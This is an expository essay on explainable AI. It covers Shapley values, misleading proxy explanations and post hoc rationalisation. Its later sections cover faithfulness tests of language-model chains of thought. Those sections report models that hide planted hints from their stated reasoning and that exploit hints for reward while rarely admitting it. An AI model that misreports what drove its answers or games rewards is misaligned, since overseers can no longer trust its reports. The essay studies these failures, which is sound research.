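A model needs all its inputs to produce an output, so we have to choose how to fill in any that are missing. When features are correlated, different ways of filling in the missing inputs can give very different answers.

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score equal to x₁, the size of her debts, and doesn't use x₂, the number of credit cards she has. Both variables are standardized, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They are jointly normal (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9. An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a score of 1, which is one point above average, and that point is what there is to divide between the two variables.

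Three of the four quantities don't depend on how one fills in missing features. With no features known, the expected score is the average, so v(∅) = 0. With both known, v({1,2}) = 1. With only her debts known, v({1}) = 1 as well, because the model uses nothing else. That leaves v({2}), the expected score when only the number of cards is known.

*Conditional* Shapley values fill in the missing debts from the correlations in the data. Among people with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.9, so v({2}) = 0.9 and

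φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

*Marginal* Shapley values set the known features and draw the missing ones from the whole population, which ignores the correlation between them. The average of x₁ in the whole population is 0, so v({2}) = 0 and

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The conditional method gives nearly half of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for linear models with two standardized features. For this model, the unused feature's credit is half the correlation times x₂, so its share grows with the correlation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the extreme case of two features that always have the same value. The model uses only one, but the conditional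 method splits the credit equally between them.

The conditional values measure how much we learn about the output from knowing this feature. Someone who learned only that the applicant has many cards should raise their estimate of her score from 0 to 0.9. The marginal values measure how much the output would change if someone set this feature to her value and left the others alone.

To lower her score, the applicant needs the answer to the second question. If she cancels enough cards to bring x₂ down to 0, her score stays at 1 because the model uses only her debts, though the conditional values might lead her to expect a drop of 0.45. If she instead keeps all her cards and pays off enough debt to bring x₁ down to 0, her score falls to 0.

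Cancelling cards could lower her score indirectly if having fewer cards led her to borrow less. But this would depend on her habits, and the score would fall only because her debts had. Janzing and colleagues separate these questions by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, no matter how the real characteristics affect each other. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) can also count such indirect effects, but someone first has to specify which features influence which.

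### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are right for explaining a model, because they correspond to interventions on its inputs. Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound, because it treats correlation as causation. He shows that, with two features, the conditional values are the average of the values from two opposite causal stories.

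If the applicant's debts determine the number of cards, debts get all the credit, so the values are 1 for debts and 0 for cards. If the number of cards determines debts, the values are 0.1 for debts and 0.9 for cards. Averaging the two gives 0.55 and 0.45. But these assumptions can hardly both be true, and neither is true if something else, such as income, causes both features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on what one wants to know. They trained a model to predict defaults on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. Starting at the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley values.

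This result supports using marginal values for applicants, but it was almost guaranteed. Chen and colleagues used a linear model, in which a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the predicted log odds of default when that feature is set to its average. The test also measured only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that the changes would help anyone repay a loan.

One argument for conditional values comes from a genetics experiment that used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The trained model tends to rely on one gene from a correlated group rather than the others, and that gene can easily be the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking by marginal values did.

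Conditional values worked better because a researcher looking for genes to test in the laboratory would rather have a few false candidates than miss a true one, not because these values can tell causes from proxies. A loan applicant can't run such tests on every feature in her list. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue that attributions based on associations can at best suggest hypotheses, and that a stronger claim needs evidence about what happens when someone intervenes.

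Conditional values can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from four features, including waist size but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with those four. A bank that has removed ethnicity from its model might want to know that the remaining features still carry much of the same information. Chen and colleagues add that there are other ways to find this out, such as checking the correlations.

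Marginal values have a different weakness. Setting features independently can create people who don't exist, such as Rozenfeld's example of a driver's licence holder under 16. This does no harm in the applicant's case, since the model doesn't use x₂. But a more complicated model may behave strangely on combinations absent from its training data, and the marginal values will reflect this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both approaches have serious problems.

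Users may also find correct marginal values hard to accept. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that people can be confused when an explanation seems to contradict how features correlate in the data. An applicant who knows that debts and credit cards nearly always rise together may wonder why one gets a value of 1 and the other 0. The values differ because the bank's formula contains only one of them.

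A feature can be a cause of a model's output without being correlated with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from their weight on a scale while dressed and the weight of their clothes. It should subtract the clothes' weight from the scale reading. If heavy and light people wear similar clothes, the clothes' weight is uncorrelated with body weight, but for a given scale reading, each extra kilogram of clothes lowers the model's output by a kilogram.

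Afroogh and colleagues regard explanations that highlight such features as misleading, and suggest that age could be one in a loan model. Highlighting the feature would mislead someone who wanted to know what predicts default. But an explanation of the model that left the feature out would be wrong, because changing the feature changes the model's output.

### Acceptable proxies

Correlated features also make it possible to describe a model's outputs very accurately while hiding what it uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did this deliberately. They measured an account's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model, and proved that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule this out. If two features always have the same value and the model uses the second, a rule that mentions only the first will match every output.

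They then tested the idea on bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can wait for trial at home. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most strongly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and missed court dates.

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two features the students wanted. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly and test whether those who knew how it worked would trust it. They also produced three other sets of rules that closely matched its outputs. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of these other sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to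 deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Account with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Account with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Account with acceptable features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students were judging the same model. Most of those who saw race and gender in the rules rejected it, while most of the others accepted it, and the reasons they gave fit this pattern. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference between one in ten and seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance. Because the participants were law students, the study doesn't show how experienced judges would react.

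The students had good evidence of what the model would decide for most defendants, because the account matched it in 98% of cases. But the match was much weaker evidence of how the model decides, which they needed to know to judge whether it was fair. The account would also stop matching the model if the link between race and the features in the account weakened, because the model would still use race.

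A proxy can also lead people to distrust a model. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation that suggested a criminal justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. An accusation of bias based on such an explanation would be as poorly supported as the students' trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other participants explore the model by asking for different accounts, such as how it treated people of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a feature is harder to hide from someone who can ask about it.

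### Features typical of a class

In the bail study, the features in the misleading accounts at least came from each defendant's file. A generated reason can also mention something that isn't in the input. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that identifies a bird's species from a photograph and writes a sentence about why the bird belongs to that species. They trained the sentence writer on people's descriptions of birds. It received the image and the predicted species, and training rewarded sentences that helped distinguish that species from others.

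"Generating Visual Explanations" (Hendricks et al., 2016) distinguishes *introspective* explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from *justification* explanations, which describe how the visual evidence fits the output. The paper's system produced justification explanations, which were not presented as reports of what the classifier had used.

But a sentence could also fail as a justification. Because the writer was given the predicted species, it could learn which features usually go with that species and mention them whether or not they were visible. For example, if most birds of a species have red eyes, it might mention a red eye even when the bird in the photograph is facing away. This is like telling the loan applicant she has no savings, without looking at her file, just because most people who default have none.

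Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Grounding Visual Explanations* by adding a component that searches the image for each phrase of a sentence and scores sentences higher when it finds their phrases. An explanation that mentions a red eye is then more likely to describe the bird correctly. But this doesn't show that the classifier used the eye, since it might have recognised the species from the water behind the bird.

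### What readers conclude about the world

An explanation that correctly describes a model can still give readers false beliefs about the world. Afroogh and colleagues argue that current methods encourage this mistake. They write that listing age as important in a loan decision doesn't show whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for another variable or reflects past bias in the data. But developers present such lists as "reasons" and "decision factors", often to doctors and other professionals who need to know about causes in the world.

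One reply is that a method for explaining models shouldn't also have to explain the world. Afroogh and colleagues anticipate this and accept that the methods can be useful for analysing models. They object that developers also want professionals to trust and act on a model's predictions, which involves more than the model. This seems a fair criticism of how people present the methods, but it doesn't make a correct account of an output wrong. The harm this presentation does depends on whether readers actually confuse the causes of a model's output with causes in the world.

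Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, using the counterfactual explanations that Buijsman defends as correct descriptions of a system's behaviour. They asked 93 people to imagine advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment.

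Some of the factors, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, like owning an office plant, seemed irrelevant, and some, like the penthouse, were more likely effects of a high salary. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it to try to raise his salary. The first rating measured belief in a correlation and the second belief in a cause.

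People who read the counterfactuals rated the recommendations higher than either of the other groups did. But their expectations of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of people who had only heard the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about causes but not about correlations. The effect was small and didn't appear for education or employment sector, which people already rated highly.

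Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and warned half of them, both at the start and before the questions about each factor. For those who read counterfactuals, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors need not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. The counterfactuals again raised the ratings for recommendations among people who weren't warned. Ratings were lower among those who were, and no longer significantly different from those of people who had only heard the prediction.

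The warning may not have removed every false belief, however. In the preprint's table of comparisons, Tešić and Hahn report that people who read both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave significantly different recommendation ratings from people who had heard nothing about AI. So did people who had heard only the prediction. The warning therefore seems to have cancelled the added effect of the counterfactuals, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system uses a factor at all.

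Tešić and Hahn also measured people's causal beliefs indirectly, inferring them from the advice people would give. Some participants may have taken the counterfactuals as hints about what the researchers wanted them to recommend, and the warning as a hint to stop. But people outside the laboratory also read counterfactuals as advice, and many developers offer them for that purpose.

The students in the bail study also received a warning. Lakkaraju and Bastani told them beforehand that the accounts were correlational, not causal, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway. Every student got the warning, so the study can't show whether it lowered their trust. The warning was also less specific than the one about salaries, which stated the conclusion people should not draw. The students would have had to work out for themselves that a model described in terms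 of defendants' jail records might actually be using the defendants' race.

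## Reasons composed after the decision

Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote their accounts of the bail model separately from the model and meant them to mislead. But an account can also misstate the causes of a decision without anyone trying to deceive. This can happen when one process makes the choice and another, which may have little information about the first, supplies the reasons. Researchers call an account produced this way *post hoc*. People give post hoc accounts of their own choices, and psychologists studied this long before anyone built a machine that did the same.

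### People's reports of their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. A reason such as a finer knit could justify preferring one pair of stockings, but it can't explain why shoppers preferred one of four identical pairs.

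In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some of the pairs were meant to cue particular answers. For example, the researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

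These reasons may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that a cue may have worked only in combination with another factor, which may have mattered more. They also concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Their theory is that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, using beliefs they share with everyone around them. If so, an outsider who knows only the general situation should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge the applicant on four qualities. The researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other women, who had not seen a file, guessed how such details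 would affect them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Quality judged | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

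Recent work suggests that people sometimes pass this test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. Observers saw all of someone's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their reports explained only half as much of the variation in the weights as the choosers' own reports did for homes, and a fifth as much for films.

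So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer doesn't. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and every feature was in plain view. Nothing in the task resembled the position of the stockings, which influenced people without seeming relevant. Participants were also less accurate about how they combined the features, and only 35% to 47% of them reported their method entirely correctly.

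*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that the sceptics were looking for the wrong thing, because the stockings' position was a cause of the decision process, while introspection is about the process itself. This may be a sound defence of introspection, since a shopper could correctly report that she compared the fabrics without knowing what influenced the comparison. But a listener still wouldn't learn from her report why she chose the pair on the right.

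### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

The word-pair experiment shows that the cues affected the group, but it doesn't show which students would have said "Tide" anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify individual reports that had to be false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

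Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of 354 trials. Counting later reports, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as detailed and confident as their reasons for the faces they had chosen. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked the woman's dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

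Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, but people may notice more than they say. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, the 32 participants immediately reported a problem in only 16.9% of swapped trials. When the researchers also counted problems reported after the task, 75% of participants had noticed at least one swap.

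Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, used photographs on a computer screen instead of a card trick. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once, and afterwards they picked out 84% of them from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, even on trials where they didn't mention it. Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the experiment. Of these ten, nine said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

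These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose. The tasks differed, so the results don't show that everyone in the original study noticed the card trick. But whether the speaker noticed matters less to the listener, because people can produce fluent reasons for a choice they never made, and those reasons sound much like the ones they give for real choices.

### Programs that write the account separately

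Some researchers have deliberately built programs that compose reasons after the decision. The rules that MYCIN printed were accurate but not always helpful to a physician. In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson argued that a trace of a program's steps is more suitable for the engineers who maintain the program than for the people who use it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, handled by a second program. This program takes the conclusion and some information about how the first program reached it, adds further knowledge of the subject, and constructs an argument for the conclusion. The argument may reorder the original steps or leave many of them out.

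A reconstructive program could give a student the medical reason missing from Clancey's tetracycline rule, that the drug damages children's teeth, even though the advising program had never used that reason. But if the advising program had rejected the drug because of an error in its drug list, the reconstructive program could still give the same reason, and the error would stay hidden.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues applied a similar idea to machine learning in *Rationalization* (2018). They recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They then trained a neural network to translate the state of the game and a move into a similar explanation. The network could then supply reasons for the moves of a software agent that had learned the game by trial and error. They define rationalisation as explaining an agent's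 behaviour as if a human had done it.

They argue for it on practical grounds, since the agent's internal values mean little to most users, while a sentence in ordinary language is quick to produce and easy to follow. They accept that the sentence may not describe how the agent decided, and point out that people's explanations of their own behaviour often have the same flaw.

The comparison with people supports less than it seems to. The network learned what human players say in a given position, so it resembles the outsiders in the job applicant study, who were accurate only where the common beliefs were true. If the agent moves left because of a quirk of its training, the network may still produce a sentence about avoiding a truck. That matters little to someone watching for entertainment, but an engineer trying to find out why the frog keeps dying could waste a lot of time following the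 wrong explanation.

### Convincing accounts and faithful ones

*Plausibility* is how convincing an account seems to the person who reads it. *Faithfulness* is how far it matches the process that actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should evaluate the two separately, because a reader's approval is no evidence of faithfulness. An account can have either quality without the other:

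| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The bank says that debts lowered the applicant's score, and they did. | The pneumonia model gives a patient a low risk because he has asthma, and his doctor finds this absurd. |
| **Unfaithful** | A shopper says she chose the stockings for their knit, but all the pairs were identical. | The bank says it refused the applicant because she applied on a Tuesday, but its model doesn't use the day. |

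An account's column depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may convince a patient while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. An account's row depends on neither the reader nor whether the answer is right. The asthma account, for example, is faithful even though acting on it could kill someone.

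Faithfulness is also more demanding than the *fidelity* that Lakkaraju and Bastani measured, since their misleading accounts of the bail model had high fidelity.

### A language model's account of itself

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After giving an answer, it can also produce a *self-explanation*, its own account of why it gave that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, following the researcher Advait Sarkar, that a model generates its self-explanations in the same way as its other text, without access to information about how it made the prediction. A self-explanation may therefore be no more trustworthy than a sentence from a separate network, even though the same system produces both the answer and the account.

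Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and add the tens. The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, so its results are approximate, but they show a very different process from the one the model described.

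The model had probably learned the school method as something people write when they explain a sum, while training gave it a different way of doing sums. Its reply is a poor explanation of how it got 95 but an excellent justification, because anyone can use the school method to check the answer.

A model can also write out its reasoning *before* it answers, in what is called a *chain of thought*. *Reasoning models* are specially trained to do this at length. Reasoning written before the answer can't be post hoc in the obvious sense, but the model may already be likely to give a particular answer when it starts writing. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answer depended on the written steps by cutting them short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend much on the steps. They found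 that this dependence varied a great deal from task to task.

### Planting a hint

To test whether stated reasoning leaves something out, researchers most often add a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments used a similar method.

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks the question again, this time adding that a professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. The hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account should mention it. If the stated reasoning instead finds some scientific argument for B, it has left out the cause. Repeating this over many questions gives a rate:

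acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests commercial language models on medical questions, using some hints that point to the right option and some that point to a wrong one. It defines the acknowledgement rate as the share of *all* explanations that mention the hint, including those where the hint didn't change the answer. If a model would have chosen the right option without a correct hint, an explanation that omits the hint may be faithful. The study also records how often the hint changes the answer, which helps separate such cases from real omissions.

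Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always A. These features shifted the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the test on reasoning models with six types of hint. Some hints suggested an answer openly, while others hid it in the question's metadata or in grading code. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain isn't necessarily more complete. In a separate experiment, models that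 learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Across 498 questions, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

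Models were least open about consistency hints, with a rate of 35.5%, and sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, with a rate of 53.9%. Young had expected the lowest rates for hidden metadata and grading code. The influence of consistency and sycophancy hints is harder to spot from outside, because an answer that agrees with the user looks the same whether the model thought the user was right or was deferring.

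Young also compared the working a reasoning model writes first with the answer it then gives the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That may be too strong, since a final answer is normally short and leaves out most of the working, and a keyword match can show that the working mentioned the hint but not that it admitted relying on it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually see no acknowledgement of the hint.

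Omissions from a model's stated reasoning also follow a pattern. Young reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Even deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is difficult. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A 50-point gap between models is too large to be explained by the choice of method, but small differences between models, or between studies that used different methods, mean little.

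Another version of the test plants the influence in the model's own reasoning instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought telling the model to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein, along with a motive. Some motives were mild, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The paper reports that this written reasoning was a cause of the model's answer, but that the model didn't disclose it when later explaining the answer.

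A high score on any of these tests applies only to the influence that the researcher planted, and the rest of the reasoning could still be invented. But reasoning that sometimes omits an influence can still be useful. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it is an incomplete record of what the model computed. Mayne and colleagues report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that self-explanations help to predict how a model will behave, which would be surprising if they were only stock phrases.

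### Where the tests go wrong

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that current faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many tests alter the input and observe the output. For instance, if a model says it rated a film review as positive because of the word "wonderful", the tester deletes the word and checks whether the rating changes. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind such methods, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think that language models violate all three.

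A single language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same question twice. This is a problem for the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It also affects the hint test. Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have changed by chance without the hint. If the model acknowledges the hint in 40 of the other 80 cases and in none of the 20, the measured rate is 40%, while the true rate is 50%. Testers can reduce this error by asking each question several times without the hint to see how often the answer changes by itself.

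The tests also assume that a model gives similar inputs similar answers if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. But a change as trivial as removing a comma can alter a language model's answer. Even asking for an explanation may affect the decision being explained. Testers should therefore measure sensitivity to trivial changes separately, for example by making harmless edits and counting how many answers change.

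The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Deleting words is a poor test of this because it can leave unnatural text that the model wasn't trained to handle. The model may then refuse to answer or rely on general knowledge. Models sometimes still identify the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

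Herrewijnen and colleagues allow that an unchanged answer can also be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, since the word cited in the explanation wasn't needed. But something can be a cause without being necessary. If a loan applicant's debts and her missed payments would each have been enough for a refusal, deleting the debts leaves the refusal in place, though it would be odd to say that the debts had nothing to do with the refusal.

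These objections are better reasons to improve the tests than to abandon them. They seem strongest against deleting words and weaker against planting hints, since a hint adds an ordinary sentence and leaves the rest of the question intact, though a model may still react to it as something artificial. Repeated runs and harmless edits can address much of the remaining concern. Random variation could shift an acknowledgement rate by several points, but it can't easily explain why a model keeps changing its answers to match a hint and hardly ever mentions it.

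### Accounts people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues still want self-explanations to be faithful, but they also want them to be *actionable*, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and act on them. In their view, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one may be too technical to use. For example, a list of a million weights would faithfully account for the loan applicant's score but wouldn't help her. They suggest that a language model could translate the results of a faithful method into plain language, with checks to catch anything it adds or leaves out.

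They also propose treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of what happened inside the model. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Different models could also argue for different conclusions. This is an opinion paper with no experiments, so user studies would be needed to find out whether doctors would weigh the arguments or just accept the most fluent one.

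The two proposals are not fully compatible. An argument can be useful even if it had no part in producing the answer. If a system suggests measles and cites a patient's rash and fever, the doctor can examine the patient and decide whether that is right, whatever caused the system to suggest it. Requiring faithfulness makes more sense when the reader can't check the argument or wants to challenge the decision itself. The loan applicant is in both positions, and a sound argument that people with her debts are risky borrowers could hide a mistake in her file.

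### Causes without an agent's reasons

Calling all these accounts "reasons" may be misleading. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) disputes the claim, made by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues, that explanation methods can reveal a model's reasons for its output. Graff considers two families of theories about how reasons explain an agent's actions and argues that neither fits an opaque model.

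The first family looks for the agent's reasons among the states that cause or dispose it to act. But a person who acts for a motivating reason also sees something as counting in favour of the act, as John did when he gave blood to get a test. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude.

On the second family of theories, a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation should also be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought it right. This only makes sense if the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. For example, a loan officer who refuses someone because of her debts can say why debt worries him. A feature attribution for a scoring model reports the effect of the model's negative weight on debt, but it doesn't show that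 the model has any concern about debt.

Graff concludes that these methods are better described as offering causal explanations, and that talk of reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much. The argument is persuasive for a scoring model but harder to apply to a language model, which will readily answer a question about why debt matters and give several more reasons if the user keeps asking. The hint tests cast doubt on whether such answers accurately describe what caused the model's output, but they can't settle whether the model has concerns or beliefs.

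Even if the scoring model has no reasons, the applicant can still ask the bank's managers why they decided to use it and why they set the cutoff at 600.

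## When a justification is enough, and why users may prefer one

The managers' answer could be all the applicant needs or no use to her, depending on what she has to do next. A loan officer dealing with the same score has to decide whether to follow it, and an engineer may have to find out why the model keeps producing scores like it.

| What the person must do | What they need to know | Is a justification enough? |
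|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the answer | How reliable the system is in cases like this one | Yes, unless something suggests that this case is unusual |
| Defend the answer to others | The evidence for it and the norms that apply | Usually |
| Contest the answer | The factors the system actually used | No |
| Change the answer | The causes of the output that they can alter | No |
| Repair the system | The process that produces its outputs | No |
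| Learn the subject | The causes of the outcome | Only if it includes those causes |

### Working through the goals

Suppose a loan earns the bank £300 if the borrower repays it and costs £2,700 if she defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is 300(1 − p) − 2,700p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. If a model predicts that an applicant will default, and the loan officer knows that such predictions are right 84% of the time for similar applicants, the officer should refuse the loan. Knowing which entries produced the score would matter to this decision only if it could bring p below 10%. Occasionally it could, for example if the officer remembered that the applicant had paid off a loan last year. Without a specific doubt of that kind, the success rate is enough to justify refusing.

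If a supervisor asks the officer to defend the refusal, he can cite the default rate among borrowers with similar debts and the bank's lending policy. This is enough as long as the refusal was right. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives users good reasons to accept its output as correct, from an accountable one, which lets them allocate blame if the output is wrong. If the refusal was a mistake, the supervisor will want to know whether the fault lay with the model, the file or the officer, and the default rate and the policy don't show which.

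To contest her score, the applicant needs to know what went into it, since the mistake may be in her file. The same information helps her decide whether contesting it is worth the trouble. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, list this among the legal uses of reasons, since both sides can estimate the chances of an appeal before anyone makes one.

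To get a different decision, she needs *recourse*, which means something she can do to change it. Suppose the model takes off five points for every £1,000 of debt, and she lost 50 points because she owes £10,000. She is 20 points short of the 600 cutoff, so paying off £4,000 would bring her up to it. The model may also take off points for her age, which would be just as much a cause of her score, but she can't change her age. A list of causes ordered only by size could therefore begin with several she can do nothing about.

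An engineer repairing a system needs to know more about how it works. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) cites a model that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation method showed that the model relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and most of the huskies did not. The model could have scored very well on more photographs of the same kind. An engineer who knew only that score would have no reason to collect photographs of huskies in snow.

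People who want to learn the subject need to know what caused the outcome, as Clancey's medical students did with the tetracycline rule. Researchers also need to know the cause when a model predicts an illness unexpectedly well.

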